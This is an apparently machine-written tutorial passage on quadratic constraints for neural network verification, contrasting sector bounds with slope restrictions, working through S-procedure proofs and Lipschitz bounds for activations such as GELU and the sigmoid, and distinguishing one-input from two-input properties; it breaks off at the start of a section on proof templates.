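# Pointwise sector constraints and incremental constraints on neural network activations

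## Networks, activations and proofs by quadratic constraint

A feed-forward neural network alternates affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, with activation functions, which act on each component of the vector separately. A guarantee about such a network, for instance that no small change to an image alters its label, needs a proof that covers infinitely many inputs at once. One family of proofs replaces the activation function's formula with some inequalities that the function always satisfies. Such inequalities are called quadratic constraints when they are quadratic in the function's input and output. Quadratic constraints come from robust control, the study of feedback systems with imperfectly known parts. *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (Lessard, 2022) traces the simplest of them to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in 1944.

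### The network and its activations

A network with m hidden layers and input x computes

w₀ = x

vₖ = Wₖwₖ₋₁ + bₖ and wₖ = φ(vₖ), for k = 1, …, m

f(x) = Wₘ₊₁wₘ + bₘ₊₁

The weight matrices Wₖ and bias vectors bₖ are fixed after training. The vector vₖ is the input to the activations of layer k, and wₖ is their output. The same scalar function φ acts on every component, and a neuron is one component together with its activation. Below, v denotes the input of an activation and w = φ(v) its output.

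Four activation functions will recur.

| Activation | φ(v) | Outputs | φ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(0, v) | 0 and above | 0 |
| tanh (hyperbolic tangent) | (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ) | between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) | between 0 and 1 | ½ |
| GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) | vΦ(v) | about −0.17 and above | 0 |

In the last row, Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most v. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the function in that row, which looks like a smoothed ReLU but is not monotone: as v increases, it falls from near zero to its minimum at about v = −0.75, then rises. The sigmoid is a rescaled and shifted tanh, ½ + ½tanh(v/2). The shift matters for what follows because the sigmoid, unlike tanh, does not pass through the origin.

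A proof about f usually starts from a set X of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs should have. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier. X contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, and f returns one score for each class. The classifier is robust at the given image if the correct class has the highest score for every image in X.

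Without activations, it would be easy to bound a network's output over a box of inputs, because a chain of affine maps is a single affine map, and its maximum over a box is an explicit sum. A ReLU neuron has two linear pieces, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The network is affine within each combination, so linear programming can settle the question there, but there may be too many combinations to check. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a given set of outputs takes polynomial time when the number of piecewise-linear activations has a fixed bound. Without that bound, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all cases.

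Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) showed in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the question remains NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer. They proved the same for tanh, sigmoid and GELU networks with six neurons per layer, in a version of the question that allows a small tolerance in the answer.

### Abstraction

Exact answers being so expensive in general, one can try to prove less about more functions. Take the inequality

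w(v − w) ≥ 0,

which holds exactly when w lies between 0 and v. ReLU obeys it, because w is either 0 or v and the product is zero. So does tanh, whose output has the sign of its input and a smaller size. For GELU the product comes to v²Φ(v)(1 − Φ(v)), which is never negative. The sigmoid fails: at v = 0 its output is ½ and the product is −¼. It does obey w(1 − w) ≥ 0, since its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

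If the only fact about φ that a proof uses is w(v − w) ≥ 0, its conclusion holds for every function that satisfies this inequality, including the network's actual activation. Replacing φ with inequalities in this way is called abstraction. Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as removing the activations from the network while keeping the constraints they impose on their inputs and outputs.

Anything proved from the sector constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 holds for ReLU, but some true facts about ReLU can't be proved from it. For example, ReLU never returns a negative number, but the constraint alone can't establish this, because the identity function w = v also satisfies it and is negative whenever v is. A proof that needs this fact has to add w ≥ 0 as a further constraint. The sector constraint also doesn't require all neurons to share one function, so each neuron's w can be anywhere between 0 and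 its own v. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Adding more inequalities that the activation satisfies can help, but it makes the computation larger.

### Weighted constraints and a proof by hand

To combine many constraints mechanically, it helps to write them all in one form. A function φ satisfies the quadratic constraint given by a symmetric matrix Q if

zᵀQz ≥ 0, with z = (v, φ(v), 1), for every v.

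Doubling w(v − w) ≥ 0 to avoid fractions gives zᵀQz ≥ 0, where z = (v, w, 1) and Q has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The final 1 in z allows linear and constant terms, such as the linear term in the sigmoid's w(1 − w) = w − w². Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual definition in robust control omits this 1.

A network has many neurons, each with a constraint of its own. Give neuron i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add:

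λ₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) + … + λₙwₙ(vₙ − wₙ) ≥ 0.

The sum is non-negative for every choice of non-negative weights. If we put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, called a multiplier, and now let v and w be the vectors of all inputs and outputs, then wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0. Whoever builds the proof can choose any non-negative weights, since the network does not determine them, and most of the work of the proof is choosing them well.

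The rule for drawing a conclusion from weighted constraints is the S-procedure. Let q₁, …, qₚ be quadratic functions of a vector z, and suppose one wants to show that q₀(z) ≥ 0 wherever all of them are non-negative. It is enough to find numbers α₁, …, αₚ ≥ 0 such that

q₀(z) − α₁q₁(z) − … − αₚqₚ(z) ≥ 0 for every z.

At any point where the constraints hold, q₀ is then at least as large as a sum of non-negative terms. The new condition is useful because it must hold for every z, including vectors that no network could produce, and for quadratic functions testing a single matrix shows whether it does.

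The smallest useful example has one neuron. The claim is that w(v − w) ≥ 0 implies |w| ≤ |v|: an activation that obeys the constraint never returns anything larger in size than what it received. Here q₁ = w(v − w), and q₀ = v² − w². The proof is the identity

v² − w² = (v − w)² + 2w(v − w),

which one checks by multiplying out the right-hand side. The square cannot be negative, the constraint makes the other term non-negative, and so v² ≥ w². Lessard gives identities of the same kind for constraints with other constants in place of 0 and 1.

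The multiplier here must be 2. For a general multiplier λ, the difference v² − w² − λw(v − w) is a quadratic form in v and w whose matrix has the rows (1, −λ/2) and (−λ/2, λ − 1). The form is non-negative everywhere exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite, which requires a non-negative determinant. The determinant is −(λ − 2)²/4, which is negative unless λ = 2, and in that case the form equals (v − w)².

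### From one neuron to a network

This type of condition, which requires a matrix containing the unknown weights to be positive or negative semidefinite, is called a matrix inequality. Here the matrix entries depend linearly on the weights, so finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

Affine maps fit into the scheme by substitution. Let a network with a single neuron compute f(x) = φ(2x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let φ again obey w(v − w) ≥ 0. The affine step makes v = 2x, so the activation's constraint becomes w(2x − w) ≥ 0. The input range has a quadratic form too, namely 1 − x² ≥ 0. To show that the output never exceeds 2 in size, put weight 4 on the input constraint and 2 on the activation's:

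4 − w² = 4(1 − x²) + 2w(2x − w) + (2x − w)².

All three terms on the right are non-negative, so |w| ≤ 2. The true range is narrower for some activations, such as ReLU (0 to 2) and tanh (about −0.96 to 0.96). But no argument from the same two constraints could give a smaller interval than [−2, 2], because the identity function satisfies both constraints and reaches both endpoints.

For a network with one hidden layer of any width, Fazlyab and colleagues write the general condition as

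M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where the sign ⪯ 0 means that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z when M is the sum on the left. The vector is now z = (x, w, 1). The first matrix collects the weighted constraints on the input; for a box these are (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0, one for each coordinate with limits lⱼ and uⱼ. The second collects the weighted constraints on the activations, after substitution of W₁x + b₁ for v. The third encodes the property, so that zᵀM_out z ≤ 0 is the statement to prove. Multiply the matrix inequality by z on both sides, with x in the allowed set and w the output that the activations really produce. The first two terms are non-negative and the total is not positive, so the third term cannot be positive either. In the one-neuron network the three terms are 4(1 − x²), 2w(2x − w) and w² − 4, and they add up to −(2x − w)².

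The same method handles deeper networks with a longer z, which stacks the input and the outputs of all hidden layers. A solver can also treat the bound on the output as an unknown and minimise it, which gives the best bound obtainable from the chosen constraints and the S-procedure. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) keeps this matrix inequality and focuses on better constraints for the middle term. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) ranks semidefinite relaxation as one of the tightest methods that enclose the true outputs in a larger set. The drawback is the size of the matrix, which gains a row and a column with every neuron.

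The S-procedure can add conservatism beyond that of the abstraction. With one constraint it adds none, provided that some point satisfies the constraint strictly, as De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021) recall in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure*. With several constraints, it may fail to prove a true conclusion. For example, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 imply xy ≥ 0, but no weights α, β ≥ 0 make xy − αx − βy non-negative everywhere, because setting x = t and y = −t sends the expression to minus infinity as t grows. Adding the product of the two constraints to the list fixes this case. An infeasible matrix inequality therefore has at least three possible explanations: the property may be false, the constraints may admit functions that violate it, or the implication may be true but impossible to prove with any choice of weights.

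### One input or two

The one-neuron identity holds whatever v and w represent. So far they have been an activation's input and output at a single network input, but they can also be the changes Δv and Δw in the neuron's input and output between two network inputs. If Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 for every such pair, the same algebra gives |Δw| ≤ |Δv|, which limits how much the output can change rather than how large it can be.

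*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines both pointwise and incremental constraints, with formulas that differ only in the vector that multiplies the matrix. The premises are not interchangeable, however. GELU satisfies the inequality for values but violates it for differences, because its output falls as the input rises over part of its input range. The matrix inequality looks the same in either case and a solver returns the same weights, so interpreting the result requires knowing whether v and w are the values at one input or the differences between the values at two inputs.

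## Sector bounds and slope restrictions on a single activation

The inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 is a sector bound on values, and Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 is the corresponding slope restriction on differences. Both use the interval [0, 1], and each has a general form with two constants. A slope restriction implies a sector bound only for functions that are zero at zero.

### Sector bounds

A function φ lies in the sector [a, b] if φ(0) = 0 and

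a ≤ φ(v)/v ≤ b for every v ≠ 0.

The ratio φ(v)/v is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (v, φ(v)), so the graph of φ has to stay between the lines w = av and w = bv. A single quadratic inequality expresses the same condition:

(w − av)(w − bv) ≤ 0 for every v, where w = φ(v).

For v ≠ 0, dividing (w − av)(w − bv) ≤ 0 by v² gives (w/v − a)(w/v − b) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when w/v lies between a and b. At v = 0 the inequality becomes w² ≤ 0, so φ(0) = 0. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas assume φ(0) = 0 separately, although the inequality already implies it for finite a and b. The matrix form is zᵀQz ≥ 0, where z = (v, w) and Q has rows (−2ab, a + b) and (a + b, −2), because zᵀQz = −2(w − av)(w − bv). With a = 0 and b = 1 this is twice w(v − w), as before.

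*Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Turner, 2021) allows the constants a and b to be any real numbers, including negative ones, while *Reach-SDP* (2020), which computes reachable sets for systems with neural network controllers, requires a ≥ 0. Subtracting a linear function converts the first case into the second, because if φ lies in the sector [a, b], then φ(v) − av lies in [0, b − a].

A function in one sector also lies in every wider one, and proofs usually work best with the narrowest. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) instead seeks a wide sector by fixing the upper constant near the function's slope at the origin and looking for the smallest lower constant that the surrounding system tolerates.

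### Slope restrictions

For two inputs v₁ and v₂, let Δv = v₁ − v₂ and Δw = φ(v₁) − φ(v₂). The function φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if

α ≤ Δw/Δv ≤ β for every pair with v₁ ≠ v₂.

The ratio is now the slope of the chord between two points of the graph. The quadratic version is

(Δw − αΔv)(Δw − βΔv) ≤ 0 for every v₁ and v₂,

and its matrix is the sector matrix with α and β in place of a and b. The quadratic version also takes care of signs. The shorter statement αΔv ≤ Δw ≤ βΔv is correct only when Δv is positive, and both of its inequalities reverse when Δv is negative. The product stays the same if v₁ and v₂ change places.

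When the two inputs coincide, Δv and Δw are both zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so a slope restriction does not constrain φ(0). Adding a constant to φ leaves the differences unchanged, so φ and φ + 5 obey the same slope restrictions. At most one of them can lie in a finite sector, because a finite sector requires φ(0) = 0.

A slope restriction on [−L, L] means |Δw| ≤ L|Δv|, so L is a Lipschitz bound for the activation. If the lower slope bound α is at least 0, the function never decreases. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, call functions with slopes in [−1, 1] non-expansive and functions with slopes in [0, 1] monotone non-expansive.

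Control theorists turned to slope restrictions because sectors are permissive. As Turner explains, many functions share one sector, and a result that uses only the sector has to hold for all of them. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lure Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (2015) likewise points out that a function in a sector may have any local slope.

### Chords and derivatives

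Some papers bound the derivative instead of the chord slope used above. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) and Drummond, Turner and Duncan's *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (2021) both state the condition as α ≤ φ′(v) ≤ β. The two versions are equivalent for a function that is differentiable everywhere. If all chord slopes lie between α and β, so does the derivative, because it is a limit of chord slopes. Conversely, by the mean value theorem, every chord slope equals the derivative at some point between the chord's ends. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses this theorem to get a Lipschitz bound of 2 for several activations, including the sigmoid and GELU, because their derivatives stay below 2 in absolute value.

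ReLU has no derivative at zero, but it still satisfies the slope restriction because the slope of any chord that crosses zero is a weighted average of 0 and 1, the slopes on either side.

A function with a jump has no finite slope bound at the jump, even if its derivative is zero everywhere else. Let φ(v) be 0 for negative v and 1 otherwise. A check of the derivative that ignores single points would give the slope interval [0, 0], but the chord from −ε to ε has slope 1/(2ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks to 0. Networks that run in low-precision arithmetic have such jumps because they round their values, and a rounding function is a staircase.

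A continuous function can pass the derivative test and still violate the slope restriction. The Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, yet its derivative is zero outside a set of total length zero, and some of its chords are arbitrarily steep. The derivative test is valid for continuous functions with finitely many kinks, which include the usual activations. Turner instead uses a generalised derivative, which at a kink takes every value between the slopes on the two sides.

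### A sector at every point of the graph

A sector need not have its corner at the origin. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied control systems that may settle at an equilibrium where the neurons' inputs are not zero, and they measured the sector from there. Let v* be a chosen input and w* = φ(v*). Then φ has the offset sector [a, b] at (v*, w*) if

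(w − w* − a(v − v*))(w − w* − b(v − v*)) ≤ 0 for every v.

The two bounding lines now cross at (v*, w*). An ordinary sector bound is the offset sector at (0, 0).

An activation φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if and only if it has the offset sector [α, β] at every point of its graph.

To prove the equivalence, suppose first that φ is slope-restricted, and let v* be any point. Setting v₁ = v and v₂ = v* in the slope inequality gives Δv = v − v* and Δw = w − w*, which is the offset sector inequality at v*. Conversely, suppose that φ satisfies the offset sector inequality at every point, and let v₁ and v₂ be any two inputs. The offset sector inequality at v* = v₂, evaluated at v = v₁, is the slope inequality for this pair.

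Two crossing lines with slopes α and β illustrate both conditions. An activation satisfies the sector bound if its graph stays between the lines when they cross at the origin. The slope restriction requires this to hold when the crossing is moved to every point on the graph.

An offset sector at one chosen point is a weaker condition than a slope restriction, and it may allow a narrower interval. The slopes of tanh range from 0 to 1, but only chords between points near the origin have slopes close to 1. The steepest chord from the point at v* = 1, where w* ≈ 0.76, touches the curve near v = −0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82, so tanh has the offset sector [0, 0.82] at v* = 1. Limiting the range of inputs can narrow this sector further.

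### When a slope restriction gives a sector bound

Setting v₂ = 0 in the slope restriction gives

α ≤ (φ(v) − φ(0))/v ≤ β for every v ≠ 0.

A function φ with slope restricted to [α, β] lies in a finite sector exactly when φ(0) = 0. The slope restriction implies that the chord slope (φ(v) − φ(0))/v lies in [α, β] for every v ≠ 0. If φ(0) = 0, this is the sector bound [α, β]. Otherwise, φ(v)/v equals the chord slope plus φ(0)/v, and φ(0)/v grows without limit in magnitude as v approaches zero, so no finite sector contains φ.

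The sigmoid w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) has derivative w(1 − w), which is positive and reaches its maximum of ¼ at v = 0, where w = ½. Its slope interval is therefore [0, ¼], as Pauli, Koch and colleagues note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas list [0, 1], which is valid but four times as wide as necessary. No finite sector through the origin contains the sigmoid, because w/v tends to plus infinity as v approaches zero from above and to minus infinity as v approaches zero from below.

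It does have the offset sector [0, ¼] at (0, ½):

(w − ½)(w − ½ − v/4) ≤ 0.

Multiplying out gives w² − w − vw/4 + v/8 + ¼ ≤ 0. The matrix form needs the longer vector z = (v, w, 1) to express the linear and constant terms.

Drummond and colleagues prefer to move the function, and list a "shifted sigmoid" among the activations that obey both kinds of bound. The shift costs nothing in a network. Let ψ(v) = φ(v) − ½, and let u be the vector of ones. The next layer receives

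Wₖ₊₁wₖ + bₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ψ(vₖ) + (bₖ₊₁ + ½Wₖ₊₁u),

so a network with activation ψ and the biases in brackets computes the same function as the original. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵛ), needs the same treatment. Its slopes lie between 0 and 1, but its value at zero is ln 2, about 0.69, and *Deep Neural Networks with General Activations* (2025) centres it before use.

### Definitions and names that differ

Drummond and colleagues include φ(0) = 0 in the definition of a slope restriction, as do Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. Under that definition, a slope restriction always implies a finite sector, and the sigmoid is not slope-restricted unless it is shifted to pass through the origin. Gokhale and colleagues, Pauli and colleagues, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas do not constrain φ(0). The unshifted sigmoid is then slope-restricted, but deriving a sector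 bound from the slope restriction requires the extra assumption φ(0) = 0. Applying the first group's implication to the second group's list of activations therefore gives a false sector bound for the sigmoid.

The phrase "slope-restricted in the sector [α, β]" adds to the confusion. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas use it, as do Pauli and colleagues. It also appears in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. In each case the condition applies to the slopes of chords, and "sector" refers only to the interval of allowed slopes.

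Control papers use their own terms for these conditions. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) calls a condition on pairs of inputs an "incremental sector condition". *Contractivity Analysis and Control Design for Lur'e Systems* (2025) calls the condition on pairs incremental sector boundedness and the condition on the derivative differential sector boundedness. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) also uses the term "incremental sector condition", but its formula compares each input only with its steady-state value. Taken literally, that formula describes an offset sector at a single point.

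A constraint's formula is a better guide to its type than its name. A sector bound contains only one input, an offset sector compares that input with a fixed reference point, and a slope restriction compares any two inputs.

*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) defines incremental constraints in full and obtains pointwise constraints by omitting the second input. This definition is sound, but a matrix that is valid for an activation's differences may not be valid for its values. For example, the matrix for the slope interval [0, ¼] is valid for the sigmoid's differences but not for its value at v = 0.

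### Why a sector bound gives no slope restriction

Turner notes that the implication from slope to sector does not generally reverse, even for functions that pass through the origin. Any such function has the form φ(v) = v·g(v), where the factor g(v) = φ(v)/v acts as a gate on the input. The sector [a, b] requires the gate to stay between a and b. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU this way, each with a gate between 0 and 1. SiLU, also known as Swish, is v times the sigmoid of v. Where the gate has a derivative, the product rule gives

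φ′(v) = g(v) + v·g′(v).

A sector bound limits the first term but not the second, which can be large if the gate changes quickly or v is large.

GELU's gate is the normal distribution function Φ, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so GELU lies in the sector [0, 1]. Writing p(v) for the normal density, its derivative is Φ(v) + v·p(v). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) finds the extremes by differentiating again, which gives p(v)(2 − v²). The slope therefore rises between v = −√2 and v = √2 and falls outside that interval. At √2 it equals

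Φ(√2) + √2·p(√2) ≈ 0.921 + 0.208 ≈ 1.129.

GELU's slopes at v and −v always add up to 1, so its maximum slope of about 1.129 implies a minimum of about −0.129. GELU therefore violates both bounds of the slope restriction [0, 1]. Its output falls from −0.046 to −0.159 as v increases from −2 to −1, and rises by 1.113 as v increases from 1 to 2.

The function v(1 + sin v)/2 is a more extreme case. Its gate, (1 + sin v)/2, again stays between 0 and 1, but its slope at v = 2πn is ½ + πn, which grows without limit with n, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant. The graph swings between the two edges of the sector, from w = 0 at v = 2πn − π/2 to w = v at v = 2πn + π/2. With n = 10, an input change of about 3.1 moves the output from 0 to 64.4.

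Rounding to the nearest integer lies in the sector [0, 2], with the largest ratio of output to input at v = ½, which rounds up to 1. But it has no finite upper slope bound, because chords across each jump can be arbitrarily steep.

| Function | φ(0) | Narrowest sector through the origin | Narrowest slope interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| tanh | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Sigmoid | ½ | none | [0, ¼] |
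| Softplus | about 0.69 | none | [0, 1] |
| GELU | 0 | [0, 1] | about [−0.129, 1.129] |
| SiLU | 0 | [0, 1] | about [−0.100, 1.100] |
| Rounding | 0 | [0, 2] | none |
| v(1 + sin v)/2 | 0 | [0, 1] | none |

ReLU and tanh each have the same interval in both columns. Work that considers only these two activations can swap the intervals without getting a wrong number, which may be one reason the distinction is easy to overlook.

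### Using one interval in place of the other

If φ(0) = 0, the slope interval is also a valid sector, because φ(v)/v is the slope of a chord from the origin. The narrowest sector lies inside the slope interval, so using the slope interval instead can give looser bounds. For example, if the input to a GELU neuron satisfies |v| ≤ 2, the sector [0, 1] gives |w| ≤ 2, while the slope interval, used as a sector, gives |w| ≤ 2.26. Both bounds are correct, since the actual outputs run from about −0.17 to 1.95.

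Treating a sector bound as a slope bound can produce a false statement. GELU lies in the sector [0, 1], so this would give |Δw| ≤ |Δv|, which fails for the inputs 1 and 2. The Lipschitz constant of a single GELU is about 1.13. For v(1 + sin v)/2, the same reasoning would again give a Lipschitz bound of 1, but no finite bound holds.

Treating a slope interval as a sector is also unsafe when φ(0) is not zero. For the sigmoid, it would give |w| ≤ |v|/4, so inputs with |v| ≤ 0.4 would produce outputs of at most 0.1 in magnitude. The actual outputs lie between 0.40 and 0.60.

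### Activations with negative slope

In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues stated that all activation functions used in deep learning are slope-restricted with 0 ≤ α < β < ∞. GELU and SiLU, both already in print, are counterexamples. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) dates them to 2016 and 2017 and marks them as non-monotone, which means their slopes are negative in places. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas similarly claimed that all commonly used activations are gradients of convex functions. GELU is a counterexample here too, because the derivative of a convex function of one variable never decreases.

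Their list of slope intervals also contains a smaller error. It gives [0, 1] for the exponential linear unit, which equals a(eᵛ − 1) for negative v and v otherwise, with any a > 0. The slope approaches a as v approaches zero from below, so the upper limit should be the larger of a and 1.

The belief that activations are monotone persists. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) correctly calls Swish non-monotone but describes GELU, which it notes is common in large language models, as monotone. SiLU is also widely used. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) works with Llama language models, whose SwiGLU layers multiply the output of a SiLU by a second signal. *ECLipsE* (2024), which presents a faster way to compute Lipschitz bounds, states that its slope assumption holds for all commonly used activations. Its version of the assumption drops the condition α ≥ 0, so GELU satisfies it,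 but only with a negative α.

The error grows with depth. Consider ten layers of one GELU neuron each, with every weight equal to 1 and biases chosen so that each neuron's input is √2 when the network's input is √2. The slopes multiply, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.129¹⁰, or about 3.4, whereas a proof that assumed slopes in [0, 1] would give a bound of 1.

Pauli and colleagues set α = 0 in their training method and call this choice conservative for some activations. For a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, it is conservative because it makes the interval wider than necessary. For GELU, it wrongly excludes the negative slopes. In feedback systems, Gokhale and colleagues found that assuming monotone activations enlarges the set of weight matrices for which their conditions guarantee that trajectories converge. A network whose activations only seem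 monotone could therefore receive an unjustified guarantee.

A Lipschitz proof doesn't need α ≥ 0 in any case. For β > 0 and −β ≤ α < β, let c = (β + α)/(β − α). Then

β²Δv² − Δw² = c(Δw − βΔv)² + (1 + c)(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw).

The square has a non-negative coefficient, and the slope restriction makes the last product non-negative, so |Δw| ≤ β|Δv|. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives the one-neuron identity with multiplier 2. For GELU's slope interval, the multiplier is about 1.795 and the bound is |Δw| ≤ 1.129|Δv|, where 1.129 is GELU's exact Lipschitz constant.

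## Properties of one input and properties of two

A guarantee about a network f covers either every allowed input or every pair of allowed inputs. "For every x in X, f(x) is at most 2" covers single inputs, so one x with f(x) = 3 refutes it. "For every x and x′ in X, f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most 2" covers pairs, so an output of 3 refutes it only if some other input gives an output below 1 or above 5.

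### One free input

The reachable set f(X) contains every output that the network produces from inputs in X. The claim that f(X) lies inside a chosen set is a one-input property. To enclose f(X) in a polytope, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas choose directions c and, for each, look for the smallest d such that c·f(x) ≤ d for every x in X. On random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, their upper bound averaged 1.12 for one hidden layer and 2.52 for two, while the true maximum averaged 1.07 and 2.04.

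Local robustness also has one free input, although it compares each image's class with that of a given image x₀. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that x₀ is fixed, so its class is known in advance, and a single run of the network on a nearby image shows whether that image is a counterexample.

### Two free inputs

For two inputs x and x′, let Δx = x − x′ and Δf = f(x) − f(x′). The table lists some properties that must hold for every such pair. One-sided Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity, as given here, require x and f(x) to have the same dimension.

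| Property | Requirement for every x and x′ |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound L | ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ |
| One-sided Lipschitz bound μ | Δx·Δf ≤ μ‖Δx‖² |
| Monotonicity | Δx·Δf ≥ 0 |
| Invertibility with margin m > 0 | ‖Δf‖ ≥ m‖Δx‖ |
| Global robustness | if no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ |

A one-sided bound limits how fast outputs can move apart but not how fast they can move together or past each other. For example, the function −x³ has the one-sided bound 0 but no finite Lipschitz constant. The invertibility condition ensures that distinct inputs have distinct outputs. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) expresses Lipschitz bounds, one-sided bounds and invertibility as quadratic inequalities in Δx and Δf with different matrices.

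Monotonicity can also concern one input coordinate and one output, for example that a predicted risk never rises as a dose increases. The usual definition holds the other coordinates equal, but Boetius and Leue's formula for this version lets them differ between x and x′. Two inputs with the same dose then satisfy the premise in either order, so their outputs must be equal, and the network would have to ignore everything except the dose.

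If robustness at every input means that any two images within distance ε must get the same class, then all images must get the same class, because one can get from any image to any other in steps shorter than ε, as Boetius and Leue note. Global robustness in the table avoids this by limiting the change in the scores instead of forbidding a change of class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) keeps the requirement on classes but applies it only where the network is confident, meaning that its highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Images near a decision boundary may then change class, provided that the network's confidence is low there.

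### A fixed reference input

The following bound is easy to misclassify:

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ for every x in X, with x₀ fixed.

It has the formula of a Lipschitz bound, but only x is free. Running the network once on x₀ gives a known vector y₀ = f(x₀), and squaring both sides gives

‖f(x) − y₀‖² ≤ L²‖x − x₀‖².

An offset sector constraint at a known point (v₀, w₀) is a quadratic inequality in x and f(x) with known constants, so it is a one-input property. A run of the network gives each neuron's input v₀ and output w₀. The offset sector at that point is enough for a proof, without a constraint on arbitrary pairs of inputs.

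A bound of this kind applies only to pairs that include x₀. The function v(1 + sin v)/2 satisfies it with x₀ = 0 and L = 1, but has no finite Lipschitz constant. Even when both constants are finite, the fixed-centre constant can be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant.

Hashemi and colleagues express a stability condition around an equilibrium x* in terms of x − x* and f(x) − f(x*). They correctly present it as a special case of a pair property, in which the second input comes from a set with one element. Only x is free to vary, because x* is fixed. If the equilibrium were known only to lie somewhere in a region, the proof would have to cover every candidate for x*, making x* a second free input.

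A property called "local" can have one free input or two. Local robustness fixes the reference image and varies one other input, while a local Lipschitz bound applies to all pairs of inputs in a small region.

Checking a thousand images one by one proves a thousand separate properties, each about a single image. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, point out that the worst result over a data set only estimates the worst case over all inputs. A control system receives inputs that nobody has checked, and local certification is usually too slow to run on each one as it arrives.

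### Two-safety properties

The same distinction appears in computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a requirement a trace property if each execution of a program satisfies or violates it on its own. An example is "No execution writes to the network after reading a file." Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect public outputs, is not a trace property, because detecting a leak requires comparing executions. The paper uses the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of executions.

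A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose failure can always be shown by finite observations of at most k executions. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. For a network, an execution is one run on one input, so output bounds are 1-safety properties and Lipschitz bounds are 2-safety properties. Showing that a scalar output is not convex can take three runs, at two inputs and their midpoint.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that a system has a k-safety property exactly when k copies of it, run side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property. For k = 2 this method is called self-composition. Two copies of a network form a larger network,

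F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)),

and a Lipschitz bound for f is a one-input property of F, whose single input is the pair (x, x′). The framework in *CertiFair* (2022) uses this construction to verify fairness across pairs of individuals. Athavale and colleagues use it to extend Marabou, a verification tool designed for single runs.

Self-composition restates the question but adds no information about the activations. A proof about F can still fail if its constraints describe each copy separately and too loosely.

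### The two proof templates

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂w + b₂, where w = φ(v) and v = W₁x + b₁. We assume that φ lies in the sector [0, 1] and has slopes in [0, 1], as ReLU and tanh do. As before, Λ is the diagonal matrix of non-negative weights.

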